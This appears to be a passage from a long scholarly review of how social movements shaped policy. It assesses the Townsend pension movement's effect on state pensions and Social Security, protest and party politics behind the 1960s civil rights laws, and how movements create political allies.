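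The study's regressions, on data that combined states and years, showed that the movement directly influenced both state pensions and the Senate vote. In the QCA, thirteen states counted as generous over the whole period from 1936 to 1949. Mobilisation was scored from 0 to 4, based on how the movement's newspaper, the *Townsend Weekly*, reported on local clubs, and assertive action was measured by the use of pension initiatives. Amenta and Elliott later repeated this analysis and got mostly the same results.

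The Senate finding concerns how individual senators voted. Lee's amendment, which is almost certainly the proposal the study examined, would have needed 20 more senators to change sides, so the movement could have gained several votes without coming near a majority. Its effect on state pensions mattered more to old people. The regressions on those pensions combine 48 states and many years into hundreds of observations, but a state's pension in one year depends heavily on its pension the year before, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

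### Four routes to a generous pension

In their 2019 reanalysis, Amenta and Elliott looked separately at the first three years, 1936 to 1938, when seventeen states counted as generous. Using six conditions, they found four combinations that reliably went with generous pensions, all in states without serious democratic obstacles.

| Conditions on the route | Generous states | Consistency | Coverage |
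|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agency, no assertive action | Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Nevada, New Hampshire | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Strong agency, Democratic government, weak public support | Arizona, Idaho, Utah, Washington | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Assertive action, strong public support, no Democratic government | Maine, Minnesota, Oregon | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Assertive action, many Townsend clubs, no Democratic government | California, Maine, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota | 0.86 | 0.34 |

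Together the routes have a consistency of 0.91 and a coverage of 0.81. The four coverage figures add up to more than 0.81 because some states are on two routes.

Some of the conditions, such as weak public support in Idaho, are not plausible causes of generous pensions. They remain because QCA keeps any condition that the states on a route share unless the evidence, or a reasonable assumption about missing combinations, justifies dropping it. The second route is better read as a strong agency and a Democratic government raising pensions where the public was not asking for especially large ones.

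Fourteen of the 17 generous states followed these routes. Eight became generous through agencies and parties, and six through routes that involved the movement. If we count Colorado as a movement success because an initiative created its pension, the split is seven to seven. Either way, at least half of the 14 became generous without a movement route, which is good evidence for the institutional politics view. Many old people would probably have received generous pensions even without the Townsend movement.

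Wisconsin is a possible counterexample. Amenta and Elliott list it under the fourth route in their table, with California and the Dakotas, but omit it from their discussion. Of the 17 states with generous pensions, three fit no route, and the other 14 are all accounted for without Wisconsin. Wisconsin therefore probably had the clubs and the electoral success but not a generous pension. One such state is compatible with a consistency of 0.86, which allows for imperfect cases.

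### Winning without a Democratic government

Both movement routes occurred in states where Democrats lacked firm control, contrary to the common summary that movements win when their allies hold office. In California, Oregon and North Dakota, electoral action seems to have achieved what a friendly government might have achieved elsewhere.

Mitchell describes Townsend's supporters as willing to vote for whichever party was promising pensions. A Republican could therefore lose their votes to a Democrat by ignoring them, but could court them and win votes that might otherwise have gone to the Democrats. In California, Merriam's victory over Sinclair made politicians in both parties careful about what they said on pensions.

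A government that Democrats did not control was not necessarily hostile. A state with divided control or a left-wing third party could also fail Amenta and Elliott's test of a Democratic government. Minnesota's governors throughout these years came from the Farmer-Labor Party and were hardly opponents of generous pensions. Minnesota is also the only state that the third route covers and the fourth does not. California, which had a conservative Republican governor, is stronger evidence that electoral action can substitute for allies.

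The measure of electoral action also has a problem. It is based on the share of a state's members of Congress whom the movement had endorsed. A state passed the midpoint above 15 per cent and received the full score at 50 per cent. But governors, state legislators and other state officials set state pensions, not members of Congress. The endorsements can explain state pensions only if they showed state politicians how many votes the movement could deliver, or if the movement was also active in state elections. Both are plausible, though the study does not test them.

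Some candidates may also have accepted an endorsement with as little commitment as Merriam had when he accepted the plan. Still, the endorsements separate the states fairly well. None of the ten least generous states had significant electoral action by this measure, while all six states on the movement routes did.

The third route gives little support to Giugni's joint-effect model, although Amenta and Elliott also treat it as support. The route includes the favourable opinion that the model requires, but it applies to states without a Democratic government and doesn't require many clubs. It fits the milder claim that public support can help electoral action.

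### States with democratic obstacles

Amenta and Elliott found that the absence of serious democratic obstacles was a necessary condition for generous pensions, with Pennsylvania as the one awkward case. They also analysed separately the states with the lowest pensions for their income and population. All ten of the stingiest states had restricted voting or patronage-based parties. The combinations of conditions associated with stinginess had a consistency of 0.94 and covered 52 per cent of the outcome.

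These results fit the model's claim that movements achieve little where officials do not have to fear the voters, but they are a weak test of it. Most of the states with the lowest pensions also had few Townsend clubs, and a movement that small would achieve nothing under any political system. Florida was the main exception, with many clubs, strong political obstacles and low pensions, but one state provides little evidence for the model.

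Gordon's account in History News Network suggests one reason the South had few Townsend clubs. The movement's members were overwhelmingly white and Protestant, but its pension would have gone to people of every race, and she thinks this put off many white southerners. A newspaper in Jackson, Mississippi, complained that white residents would be paying for black people to live in idleness. The racial order that kept black southerners from voting thus also kept the movement small in the South, so it is hard to separate the effects of restricted voting and a weak movement in the study.

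### Keeping the gains

Generous pensions did not always last. A payment that stays the same loses value when prices rise, and a legislature can let this happen without voting for a cut. Of the 17 states that were generous in 1936 to 1938, 11 were still generous in 1947 to 1949.

Amenta and Elliott added early generosity to the list of conditions and looked for combinations that led to generous pensions at the end of the period. Three of the four combinations they found included both an early generous pension and a well-organised movement. Arizona, Utah and Washington also had a strong agency and a Democratic government. Colorado and New Hampshire also had public support, Kansas had the two shared conditions without a strong agency, and Wyoming fitted two of the combinations. A reasonable explanation for the pattern is that beneficiaries who stay organised can punish politicians who let a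 pension shrink.

This list includes none of the six states on the early movement routes, where the movement had clearly won the pension. In the listed states other than Colorado, which had its initiative, either agencies or parties had brought about the generous payments or the early analysis could not explain them. The result is therefore better evidence of how movements protect benefits than of whether they can keep benefits they won through elections.

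The later analysis also explains less than the earlier one. Its coverage is 0.51, so it accounts for only about half of the outcome. The fourth route, which combines a strong movement with electoral action, a Democratic government and public support, describes only Oklahoma. The route's consistency is 0.67, below Ragin's suggested minimum of about 0.75. Oklahoma shows that a state could become generous late, but the route is poor evidence of how that happened.

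### How much weight the results can bear

The 2019 study has few cases for its number of conditions. Six conditions can combine in 64 ways, but there were only 48 states. The 14 explained states are spread over 12 combinations, so most of these combinations contain only one state. Amenta and Elliott accepted any combination with at least one state because they had so few cases. However, one generous state can't show whether a second state with the same combination would also have been generous.

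A state counted as generous if its score was above 3, which appears to mean paying about $3 a month more than expected. Amenta and Elliott placed this threshold at a gap in the data, as they did the one for a well-organised movement. A small measurement error is less likely to move a state across a gap, but they had to see how the states were distributed before setting the thresholds. They also tried stricter definitions of generosity and report substantially the same results, which is reassuring about the outcome measure.

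Their evidence on public opinion is thinner, coming from one 1938 Gallup survey that asked about 3,000 people how much an old-age pension should pay. That averages about 60 people per state, but if the survey sampled people in proportion to population, only two or three would have come from Nevada. The poll was also taken at the end of the three years it was supposed to explain, when generous pensions could already have changed what people thought was normal. Amenta and Elliott found no route in which public support alone was enough, but they could easily have missed one with such a noisy measure.

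Politicians at the time had no state polls either, so they could only guess at public opinion. This weakens the test of Burstein's argument that officials follow public opinion. A movement that could fill halls and deliver votes may have been one of the few signs of opinion that officials had. Movements today may add less information when politicians can look up the polls.

The early analysis misclassifies Colorado. It places the state on the first route, as having a strong agency and no assertive action, although Colorado's pension came from an initiative, one of the most assertive actions available to a movement. The analysis counted only endorsed members of Congress as evidence of assertive action, because very few states had held initiatives by then. Amenta and Elliott point out the problem, and removing Colorado makes little difference to the results. The measure may still have missed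 less famous campaigns.

About 17 states already had some kind of pension system by 1933, before the Townsend Plan, often after lobbying by the Fraternal Order of Eagles, a mutual aid society. California had required its counties to support the elderly poor since 1929. The study's conditions do not include these earlier laws. An established programme could have led a state to be generous in 1936, and it might also have attracted a strong pension movement.

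Old people were an unusually favourable group to campaign for, as Amenta and Elliott acknowledge. Most people expect to grow old, and many have elderly parents. Sympathy for old people did not always bring support for the Townsend Plan. In a 1939 poll that Mitchell reproduces, people over 60 split evenly on the plan, 46 per cent to 46, and 53 per cent of those under 30 opposed it. But voters who thought a $200 pension absurd could still support one of $40. A movement whose members the public fears or dislikes could not count on such support for a smaller demand, so the pension results may overstate what it could achieve.

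### Did the movement shape Social Security?

Many historians think the Townsend Plan played a small part in the development of old-age pensions. In Brownlee's summary of the most influential accounts, experts and officials inside the government chose an insurance scheme in 1935 and established it firmly in 1950. Townsend's leaders, in these accounts, lost what influence they had by attacking Roosevelt, which cut them off from the people writing the law.

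The Townsend movement can hardly have put public pensions on the agenda, since reformers had been discussing them since the 1920s. In both 1933 and 1934, the House passed a bill to give the states matching grants of up to $15 a month per elderly person. The bill closely resembled what became Old Age Assistance, and the first vote came before most Americans could have heard of Townsend. In June 1934, when the Townsend clubs were only starting to spread beyond California, Roosevelt appointed the committee that drafted the Social Security Act.

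The Townsend Plan may have helped old-age pensions through Congress. The matching-grant bill failed twice in the Senate, and Roosevelt did not support it. A larger version then passed the Senate in 1935 with only six votes against. Letters demanding $200 a month had been pouring in, and they could have made a payment of around $30 look moderate. There was also more resistance than the lopsided final vote suggests, since 149 members of the House had just voted to send the bill back to committee. But the elections of November 1934 had brought in many northern Democrats, who might have passed the bill without the letters. Both explanations predict the same vote in 1935, so the totals cannot distinguish between them.

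In *When Movements Matter*, Amenta replies partly that the account should continue past 1935. The insurance programme that officials cared about most was not yet secure, and for the next fifteen years it mattered less to the elderly than the assistance payments set by the states. The movement failed to get its own plan adopted, but Amenta argues that it gave old-age policy much of its political momentum. The state comparisons are the best evidence for this, because they link the movement to larger payments, which a single national history could not do.

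The administration asked the FBI to look into the Townsend movement, which is evidence that it took the movement seriously. The investigations show that officials feared losing an election, but not that the movement changed the bill. Evidence of influence on the law would be a draft or a legislator's vote that changed because of the Townsend clubs.

*Social Movements and “Social Security”* (2022), a later article that Amenta co-wrote, gives each side part of the credit. It examines six episodes in which the pension movement broadly influenced legislation. The movement also affected the ideas behind the policy or how the press explained it in only some of these episodes, and some of its actions backfired. On this account, pensioners could push for larger payments while officials kept control of what the payments were for. That fits the split between assistance, where the movement fought over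 amounts, and insurance, which kept the officials' principle that workers earn a pension by paying in.

The movement's part in the 1950 law is the hardest to establish. In the 1948 presidential election, only the candidate of the tiny Vegetarian Party still advocated the Townsend Plan. The 1950 law improved the insurance programme that Townsend had wanted to replace, and a Democratic president and Congress enacted it, as the institutional politics view would predict.

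## Did protest or party politics pass the civil rights laws of the 1960s?

The pension study could compare 48 states, but Congress passed each of the main civil rights laws only once, so a test of the theories has to compare different years, or a bill that passed with one that failed. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed segregation in restaurants, hotels and other businesses open to the public, and banned discrimination in employment. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 struck down many of the devices southern states had used to keep black citizens from voting. The Civil Rights Act of 1968 banned discrimination in the sale and rental of most housing. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress from January 1961 to January 1969, so party control stayed the same while protest, public opinion and the fate of civil rights bills changed.

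### Two years without a strong bill

During the 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy promised to have his party's civil rights programme introduced in Congress as one of his first acts as president. He then proposed no legislation. Filvaroff and Wolfinger (1995) write in *The Origin and Enactment of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* that he thought a bill would fail and would antagonise the southern Democrats who chaired the committees he needed for other measures. Filvaroff worked in the Justice Department and Wolfinger in the Senate while Congress considered the 1964 bill. One of the congressmen Kennedy had named in his promise told them he had never expected to hear from the president after the election.

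In 1962 the Kennedy administration gave lukewarm support to a small bill under which anyone who had completed sixth grade would meet a state's literacy requirement for voting. Southern senators filibustered it, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending debate, known as cloture, then required two-thirds of the senators voting, and two attempts each fell 21 votes short. Early in 1963 Kennedy sent Congress another modest bill that was unlikely to pass.

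In spring 1963, Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led marches against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. The police commissioner, Bull Connor, turned fire hoses and dogs on the marchers, many of them schoolchildren, and television showed the footage every evening. Business owners agreed to some of the demands in May, but bombs exploded the next night at King's motel and his brother's home, and some black residents responded by throwing rocks.

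Burke Marshall, who headed the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, returned from Alabama convinced that the protests there would spread unless Congress acted. White House opponents of a civil rights bill warned that it would lose Kennedy his southern support and delay his tax and farm bills. Filvaroff and Wolfinger report that the winning argument was that voters would blame Kennedy if unrest spread, making it as hard to run in 1964 as in a depression. Kennedy announced a strong bill on television on 11 June 1963.

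Party control was the same in 1961 as in 1963, so it can't explain this change of policy, though the change may still have depended on it. Filvaroff and Wolfinger think a president could have deplored Connor's brutality, criticised the marches and told everyone to rely on the courts, and that the public might have accepted this.

The amount of protest doesn't fully explain the laws either. *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (Andrews and Gaby 2015) uses newspaper counts in which no month of 1963 had as many southern protests as February or March 1960, when the lunch-counter sit-ins began. Yet Congress passed only a weak law that spring, under a Republican president. The protests of 1963 lasted longer, however, so the difference in legislation could be due to the protests, the president or both.

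### Region and party in the roll calls

Without their southern members, the Democrats were a minority in both houses. The votes on the 1964 bill divided by region much more than by party. The table shows votes for and against, with the South defined as the eleven former Confederate states.

| Group | House, February 1964 | Senate, June 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | 145–9 | 45–1 |
| Southern Democrats | 7–87 | 1–20 |
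| Northern Republicans | 138–24 | 27–5 |
| Southern Republicans | 0–10 | 0–1 |
| Total | 290–130 | 73–27 |

In the House, 80 per cent of Republicans voted for the bill, compared with 61 per cent of Democrats. But among northern members, 94 per cent of Democrats supported it, compared with 85 per cent of Republicans, and the only southern votes for it came from Democrats. The Democrats' overall share was lower because they held nearly all the southern seats. This is why Meyer and Minkoff's measure of Democratic strength in Congress was a poor indicator of the movement's allies.

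The Senate's vote for cloture, which limits debate, mattered most, because southern senators could otherwise have filibustered the Civil Rights Act indefinitely. According to the U.S. Senate's *Civil Rights Filibuster Ended*, the Senate had voted for cloture only five times in the previous 47 years, and never on civil rights. On 10 June 1964 it voted for cloture by 71 to 29. The U.S. Senate's *Landmark Legislation* counts 44 Democrats and 27 Republicans in the majority. In 1962, only 13 Republicans had supported cloture on a much smaller bill.

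### Assembling the votes

The bill became stronger as it moved through the House. On employment, the administration had asked only for a commission with unspecified powers to deal with federal contractors and federally funded programmes. Liberal Democrats on a House subcommittee, encouraged by civil rights lobbyists, added a much broader ban on job discrimination. Filvaroff and Wolfinger describe how this nearly wrecked the bill, because William McCulloch, a conservative Republican from small-town Ohio who had been negotiating with the administration, threatened to abandon it. Kennedy had to arrange a compromise that kept a broad ban on job discrimination but took its wording from an earlier Republican bill. The full committee approved the amended bill on 20 November 1963, two days before Kennedy's assassination.

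The Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, the lobbyists' coalition, changed the content of the law by asking for more than the administration thought Congress would accept. Street protest had its clearest effect earlier, in getting a strong bill proposed. This fits Amenta and colleagues' finding that protest has the most influence at the agenda stage.

In the Senate, the bill's managers expected 20 Democrats to oppose cloture, so they needed 20 Republican votes. At most a dozen Republicans were moderates or liberals, and the other votes had to come from plains and mountain states with few black residents or union members. Religious groups did much of the lobbying there, and a Republican senator's office arranged for undecided senators to meet local ministers, priests and rabbis on trips home. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, filed more than a hundred amendments and settled for mostly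 cosmetic changes.

President Johnson's contribution is less clear. The National Archives credits him, along with Dirksen and the Democratic floor leader, Hubert Humphrey, with overcoming the filibuster. Filvaroff and Wolfinger agree that Johnson's public support was essential, but they argue that Kennedy's team had settled the strategy before the assassination. In 164 interviews, nobody described Johnson as playing an active personal role. Filvaroff and Wolfinger's own jobs in 1964 may have led them to give more credit to the Justice Department and the Senate managers, but the November committee vote does show that most of the bargaining was over before Johnson took office.

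### Causes that built up over decades

McAdam's 1982 book starts much earlier, with the migration of black southerners, which his political process model counts as an opportunity. The migration added black voters in northern industrial states, where presidential elections were often close. Both parties had reason to court these voters, since Republicans had won 40 per cent of the black vote in 1956 and 25 per cent in 1960. Segregation also embarrassed the United States as it competed with the Soviet Union for influence in Africa and Asia during the Cold War. In McAdam's account, activists based in southern churches and colleges then used tactics that provoked white violence and forced a reluctant federal government to intervene.

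Documents from the administration support parts of this account. In June 1963 an assistant attorney general, preparing for a meeting with hotel and cinema owners, listed damage to the country's reputation abroad among the reasons to desegregate. Migration and the Cold War help to explain why a president might answer protest with a law instead of force. But because both were much the same in 1961 as in 1963, it is McAdam's point about tactics that explains the timing.

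In a 1985 book on employment discrimination, Burstein argued that Congress was following public opinion. In the mid-1940s, fewer than half of white Americans told pollsters that black people should have the same chance as white people at any job. By 1963, more than four-fifths did. The trend began long before the sit-ins, so the protests of the 1960s can't have started it.

The slow growth in support over twenty years doesn't explain the timing either, but a much faster change in opinion might. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, reports that the proportion of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. In Burstein's theory, the public must care about an issue as well as favour one side, and he accepted that protest could make people care more. The protests probably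 caused much of the rise in concern, and Kennedy's television speech may have added to it.

In *Racial Realignment* (2016), the political scientist Eric Schickler traces the sympathetic politicians to the late 1930s, when, he argues, industrial unions, black voters and urban liberals began to turn northern Democrats into supporters of civil rights. These groups worked through state parties and ordinary members of Congress, while national leaders tried to keep the South in the party. Schickler's evidence includes state party platforms and the signatures on petitions to force civil rights bills out of House committees. By the mid-1940s northern Democrats supported civil rights more than northern Republicans did, as they still did in the 1964 vote.

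If Schickler is right, a researcher who credits the 1964 Act to sympathetic Democrats rather than to activists overlooks how earlier activists changed the party. His account does less to explain the votes of northern Republicans, which were just as necessary.

### Local protest and Kennedy's decision

Most protesters in 1963 made demands of local businesses, not Congress. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, for example, students began picketing segregated cinemas and restaurants in May. The mayor favoured desegregation but would not force it on owners, and the police arrested 140 people on a single day in June. The protests ended with an agreement in July, and by October four cinemas and most restaurants and hotels had desegregated.

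Andrews and Gaby used Justice Department memos and newspaper counts from fourteen southern and border states to study how campaigns like this influenced federal policy. They argue that officials had handled earlier crises one at a time, and stopped doing so when too many campaigns broke out at once. The department counted 978 demonstrations between 20 May and 8 August 1963, and more than 2,000 in 315 cities between mid-May and the end of the year.

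The administration first tried to persuade businesses to desegregate voluntarily, and invited hotel owners, governors, union leaders and clergy to a series of meetings. By the end of the year the department saw progress in 69 per cent of southern cities. It took the lack of any progress in the other 31 per cent as proof that the country needed a law.

The memos show that officials were both worried and sympathetic. One called civil disturbances "bad for living and bad for business" and described the protesters' demands as legitimate. Piven and Cloward's theory emphasises the worry, while theories about institutional allies emphasise the sympathy. Since the same officials expressed both, the memos can't show which would have been enough on its own.

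Many of the demonstrations in the department's count also came too late to explain Kennedy's decision. The count began on 20 May, after Marshall had seen Birmingham, and many of the demonstrations took place after the speech of 11 June. Those later demonstrations could have influenced the decision only if officials expected them. Filvaroff and Wolfinger suggest that officials did, since Birmingham made Marshall fear more protests like it. Andrews and Gaby acknowledge that they gave little attention to public opinion, but reply that it changed little in the first half of 1963. The polls in Wasow's article make that hard to accept, at least as regards how much people cared about civil rights.

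The historian Kevin Young, writing in the Spokesman-Recorder (2024), thinks the movement won because boycotts hurt white business owners until they supported integration. This explains local settlements like Birmingham's well. For the federal law, there is better evidence that Kennedy's advisers feared disorder and being blamed for it. The president of the US Chamber of Commerce urged its members to support desegregation, but this followed pressure from the administration.

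### Selma and the Voting Rights Act

The historian David Garrow's *Protest at Selma* (1978) examines how King's organisation chose where to campaign next. King had learned that violence against peaceful marchers won sympathy in the national press and in Congress. In Albany, Georgia, in 1962, the police chief had restrained his officers, and the campaign led to no federal law. The sheriff in Selma, Alabama, by contrast, was known for his temper. Wasow adds that Selma was close to television stations in Montgomery, from which networks could send film to New York.

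On 7 March 1965, state troopers and the sheriff's men beat marchers on a bridge in Selma while cameras filmed. Johnson addressed Congress eight days later and submitted a voting rights bill that week. The Senate ended the filibuster in May by 70 votes to 30, with 47 Democrats and 23 Republicans in favour, and the House passed the bill 333 to 85 in July. Johnson signed it on 6 August, less than five months after it reached Congress, whereas the 1964 Act had taken more than a year.

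In Garrow's account, the marchers influenced Congress through people watching from outside the South, so the tactic needed a free press, a persuadable public and a national government responsive to public opinion. The movement thus got around the South's restricted voting, a lack of democracy that is an obstacle in the mediation model, by appealing to politicians elected by other voters.

Some kind of voting law was probably coming even without Selma. Johnson had asked the Justice Department for proposals after the 1964 election, in which Democrats won 295 of the 435 House seats. But the first option in the department's memo that December was a constitutional amendment, which 38 states would have had to ratify. The bill that followed Selma instead suspended literacy tests in much of the South and allowed federal officials to register voters there. The documents therefore give more support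 to the claim that Selma sped up and strengthened the law than to the claim that no law would have passed without it.

### Protest, news and votes

Wasow tested whether protest generally influenced the press and politicians in this way. He collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers and about 400,000 pages of congressional debate, mostly from 1960 to 1972. He asked whether one day's protests helped predict the next day's headlines or speeches, after accounting for the first day's headlines or speeches. Nonviolent protest by black Americans predicted headlines and speeches about civil rights, while violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots. As a check, he ran 18 tests of the opposite pairings, such as nonviolent protest with talk of riots, and found no link in 17 of them.

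These results fit Garrow's account, though prediction doesn't prove causation. For example, activists may schedule a march for a week when they know Congress will be debating civil rights. Wasow also found that congressional speech and news coverage helped predict other trends, so the influence probably ran both ways.

Wasow compared voting in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections between counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before the election and counties that did not. Nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

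Wasow also studied the 137 violent protests that followed King's murder in April 1968. Rain keeps people off the streets but should have little other effect on an election seven months later, so he compared rainier counties with drier ones. Using rainfall in the week after the murder, when nearly all the protests happened, he estimated that they lowered the Democratic vote in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in the month had no clear effect. Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, won about three-quarters of Wasow's simulations of the 1968 election without these protests.

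The earliest of these elections came four months after Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, so their results can't show that protest led to the law. They suggest that politicians had reason to think protest could win or lose them votes. The political scientist Ryan Enos cautioned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to later protests, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive.

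Wayne Santoro's 2002 study of fair employment laws bears more directly on what passed the 1964 Civil Rights Act. Santoro rated each law by how much it covered, what it outlawed and how strongly the government could enforce it. The Act's employment section scored far above anything from the previous thirty years. As Kolb notes, Santoro found that protest had a strong effect on policy, while Burstein found none, but Burstein measured how many legislators sponsored fair employment bills. Both findings could be right, because sponsoring a bill is easy and may simply follow public opinion, whereas passing a comprehensive law may take a crisis.

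Santoro also argued that dramatic events, meaning protest and the violence against it, produced the breakthrough, while conventional politics, such as voting and public opinion, mattered more for later laws. This is plausible, since the Voting Rights Act gave black southerners more power in conventional politics. But with one law so far ahead of the rest, the finding about dramatic events depends heavily on what happened around 1964.

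### The housing bills of 1966 and 1968

In 1966 Johnson asked Congress to ban discrimination in housing. The House passed a weakened bill in August by 259 votes to 157, while King was leading marches for open housing in Chicago. In September the Senate voted twice on cloture, and each time a majority voted in favour but fell short of the necessary two-thirds. Democrats held as many Senate seats as in 1964. The second 1966 vote appears below with the decade's other main cloture votes on civil rights.

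| Cloture vote | Subject | Democratic senators | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1962 | Literacy tests | 64 | 43–53 | Failed |
| June 1964 | Public accommodations, jobs | 67 | 71–29 | Succeeded |
| May 1965 | Voting | 68 | 70–30 | Succeeded |
| September 1966 | Housing | 67 | 52–41 | Failed |
| March 1968 | Housing | 64 | 65–32 | Succeeded |

The Senate rejected cloture once and approved it once when it had 64 Democrats, and did the same when it had 67. The size of the Democratic majority therefore explains very little about which bills passed.

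The housing bill probably lost support because open housing would reach northern suburbs. Filvaroff and Wolfinger think many northern members supported the 1964 Act because they expected it to have little effect on their own constituents. Dirksen, who had delivered the Republican votes in 1964, opposed the housing provision. Riots had also begun to change the public's concerns, and by August 1967 about 41 per cent named crime, riots or similar problems as the most important facing the country.

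The 1966 civil rights bill failed despite a friendly president, a large majority in Congress and an active movement, which is hard to explain with the mediation formula. About twenty senators came from southern states that had long restricted voting, which a defender could call a democratic obstacle, but the same was true in 1964, when the Civil Rights Act passed. The longer list of conditions for far-reaching national demands fits better because it allows for powerful opponents and high material stakes. The joint-effect model explains the failure more simply by the public's lack of support for the bill.

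The same explanation fails for the open-housing law that Congress passed two years later, in 1968. In 1973, only about a third of white Americans told the General Social Survey that they favoured such a law. The Senate rejected cloture three times in the winter of 1968. It approved cloture on 4 March, after Dirksen changed sides and accepted a compromise that exempted some homes. Four days earlier, a presidential commission on the 1967 riots had recommended a national open-housing law. The House accepted the Senate's bill on 10 April, six days after King's murder, while troops were still patrolling Washington.

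The riots after King's death may have helped in the House, but they came a month too late to explain the Senate's change of mind. The riots of 1967 are a more likely influence on the Senate. The 1968 Act also made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot. The Senate had put this clause in the bill by early March, before the assassination, although Wasow places it afterward. Members who feared disorder could vote for a concession and a punishment at once, a combination much like the one Fording found in the states' welfare and prison figures. The concession was weak, since the housing department could only try to conciliate, and most victims of discrimination had to bring their own lawsuits.

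### What the comparisons favour

| Comparison | Main differences | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 and 1963–64 | Wider protest, more public concern | Democratic control alone was not enough |
| Albany and Selma | Police violence in front of cameras | The response to protest mattered as much as the protest |
| 1964 and 1966 | A bill that reached the North, less public support | A movement and a friendly party were not enough, as the joint-effect model predicts |
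| 1966 and 1968 | More riots, Dirksen's change of side | Congress could act without majority support among white Americans |

The first comparison is the best evidence that protest mattered, because people inside the administration described why it changed its mind. But it does not favor the mediation model over the disruption and joint-effect views, because all three predict success when a movement has mass disruption, friendly officials and growing public concern together, as the civil rights movement did in 1963.

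The record also makes it hard to distinguish disruption from assertive action. Kennedy's advisers feared that disorder would lose him the 1964 election, so the marches threatened his position much as an electoral campaign would have. Piven and Cloward can claim this as a case of disruption moving an insecure government. Amenta could reply that Eisenhower's government did much less after the sit-ins of 1960, although Eisenhower could not run again and had less to lose. To decide between the two views, researchers would need a case of protest as widespread as in 1963 under an unfriendly president who was seeking re-election.

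The failures of civil rights bills in 1962 and 1966 show that Democratic control was not always enough to pass them. The 1966 failure also counts against a simple version of the political mediation model. But one country's history cannot establish which combination of conditions is sufficient, because several things changed between every pair of bills and each law altered the politics of the next. The civil rights movement was also exceptionally large, and television coverage of its opponents' violence strengthened its case. A smaller movement with a less visible grievance could have the same allies in Congress and still get much less from them.

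## Can a movement create the officials it needs?

The mediation and joint-effect models mostly treat friendly officials as either present or absent when a movement starts to campaign. But movements can also help put such officials in office, as unions and black voters did in Schickler's history of the northern Democrats. If this is common, the political context is partly a result of earlier mobilisation.

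The mediation formula partly allows for this. Assertive action includes electing endorsed candidates, and over ten years those candidates may form the friendly government that the formula treats as a separate condition. The two conditions are clearly distinct only within a single legislative session.

A movement has four ways to gain an ally in office. The residents campaigning against lead pipes could try any of them on a state senator.

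- **Conversion.** The senator, who had no view on pipes, meets families from the district and comes to favour the bill.
- **Fear of losing.** The senator still dislikes the bill but votes for it because the residents could help an opponent at the next election.
- **Replacement.** The residents help to defeat the senator and elect someone who supports the bill.
- **Winning over a party.** One party adopts pipe replacement as its position, and most of its candidates then support the bill even if their own districts have no lead pipes.

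A senator's vote for the bill looks much the same whether the residents persuaded her or frightened her. But a senator who was persuaded will probably still back the bill after the residents stop campaigning, while one who was frightened may not.

### Changing how sitting officials act

There is little evidence for conversion. Lennart Schürmann's *The impact of local protests on political elite communication* (2023) linked local school climate strikes to German legislators' attention to climate, using lists of words to search 292,949 Facebook posts and 43,644 entries from parliamentary debates. The link was stronger in parliament than on Facebook.

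A word list can't show which side a speaker is on, and some members may have raised the strikes to complain about pupils missing school. *Location matters* (2024), a study of how legislators responded to protests over Covid-19, cites earlier work by Wouters and Walgrave showing that protests can shape politicians' opinions. A change of opinion is closer to conversion, though the politician may still vote with the party.

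The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, provides better evidence on votes. It rose to prominence with rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. Large rallies may happen in places that are already becoming more conservative, so Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), compared places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry. Wasow later used much the same approach to study the riots of 1968.

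Places with good weather that day went on to have stronger local Tea Party movements, more public support for the movement's positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Madestam and colleagues also found that members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. These members were already in office, so the election of new members can't explain the change. They more likely feared losing their seats, since their voters were moving to the right and other research found that officials feared Tea Party primary challengers. Some may also have changed their minds.

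The estimated effect on voting is very large. The Harvard Crimson (2013) gives a low estimate of 440,000 protesters and 3.2 million extra Republican votes, and a high estimate of 810,000 protesters and 5.8 million votes. Both work out to about seven votes per protester. An early abstract printed in The American Prospect put the ratio at seven to fourteen, while the published abstract describes it only as well above one. Few protesters can have persuaded seven people on the day, but the estimate also includes any votes won over the next eighteen months or more by local organisations that the rallies helped to start.

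The rain method is weaker than the number of districts suggests. On any one day, rain comes from a few large weather systems, so neighbouring districts tend to be wet or dry together. If one storm happened to cover a region that was moving away from the Republicans for other reasons, the rallies would look more effective than they were.

### Replacing officials

The German climate strikes are an unusually clear case of protesters changing how other people voted, because most of the protesters were too young to vote. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2022) combined mobile phone data with records of nearly 4,000 climate protests to estimate how many people took part in each area during 2019. Where the local movement was stronger, the Green Party won more votes. One of the researchers, Maria Waldinger, told Clean Energy Wire that a strong local movement made only people with children more willing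 to vote Green. This suggests that pupils persuaded their parents, though parents may also have paid more attention to strikes at their children's schools.

Creating allies took much longer in Mississippi. The sociologist Kenneth Andrews studied the state's civil rights movement county by county. According to Amenta and colleagues, he found that the number of black candidates who won office depended significantly on the strength of the local movement. In *Local Civil Rights Struggles and School Desegregation* (2004), Andrews describes a long period in which black residents gained very little political power. By the late 1970s, civil rights groups had begun to break down the legal barriers that remained after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and counties where movement organisations had survived could then take advantage.

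The Mississippi result fits the mediation model quite well. Strong local movements produced few black officeholders while the legal barriers were in place, and removing the barriers helped most where a movement still existed. A movement's ability to create allies therefore also depended on the political context.

A black officeholder was not necessarily an ally of the movement. Amenta and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish activists who gain office from officials who merely belong to the group the activists represent. They also point out that American activists are far more likely to be appointed to a government position, for example in an agency or on a commission, than to win an election.

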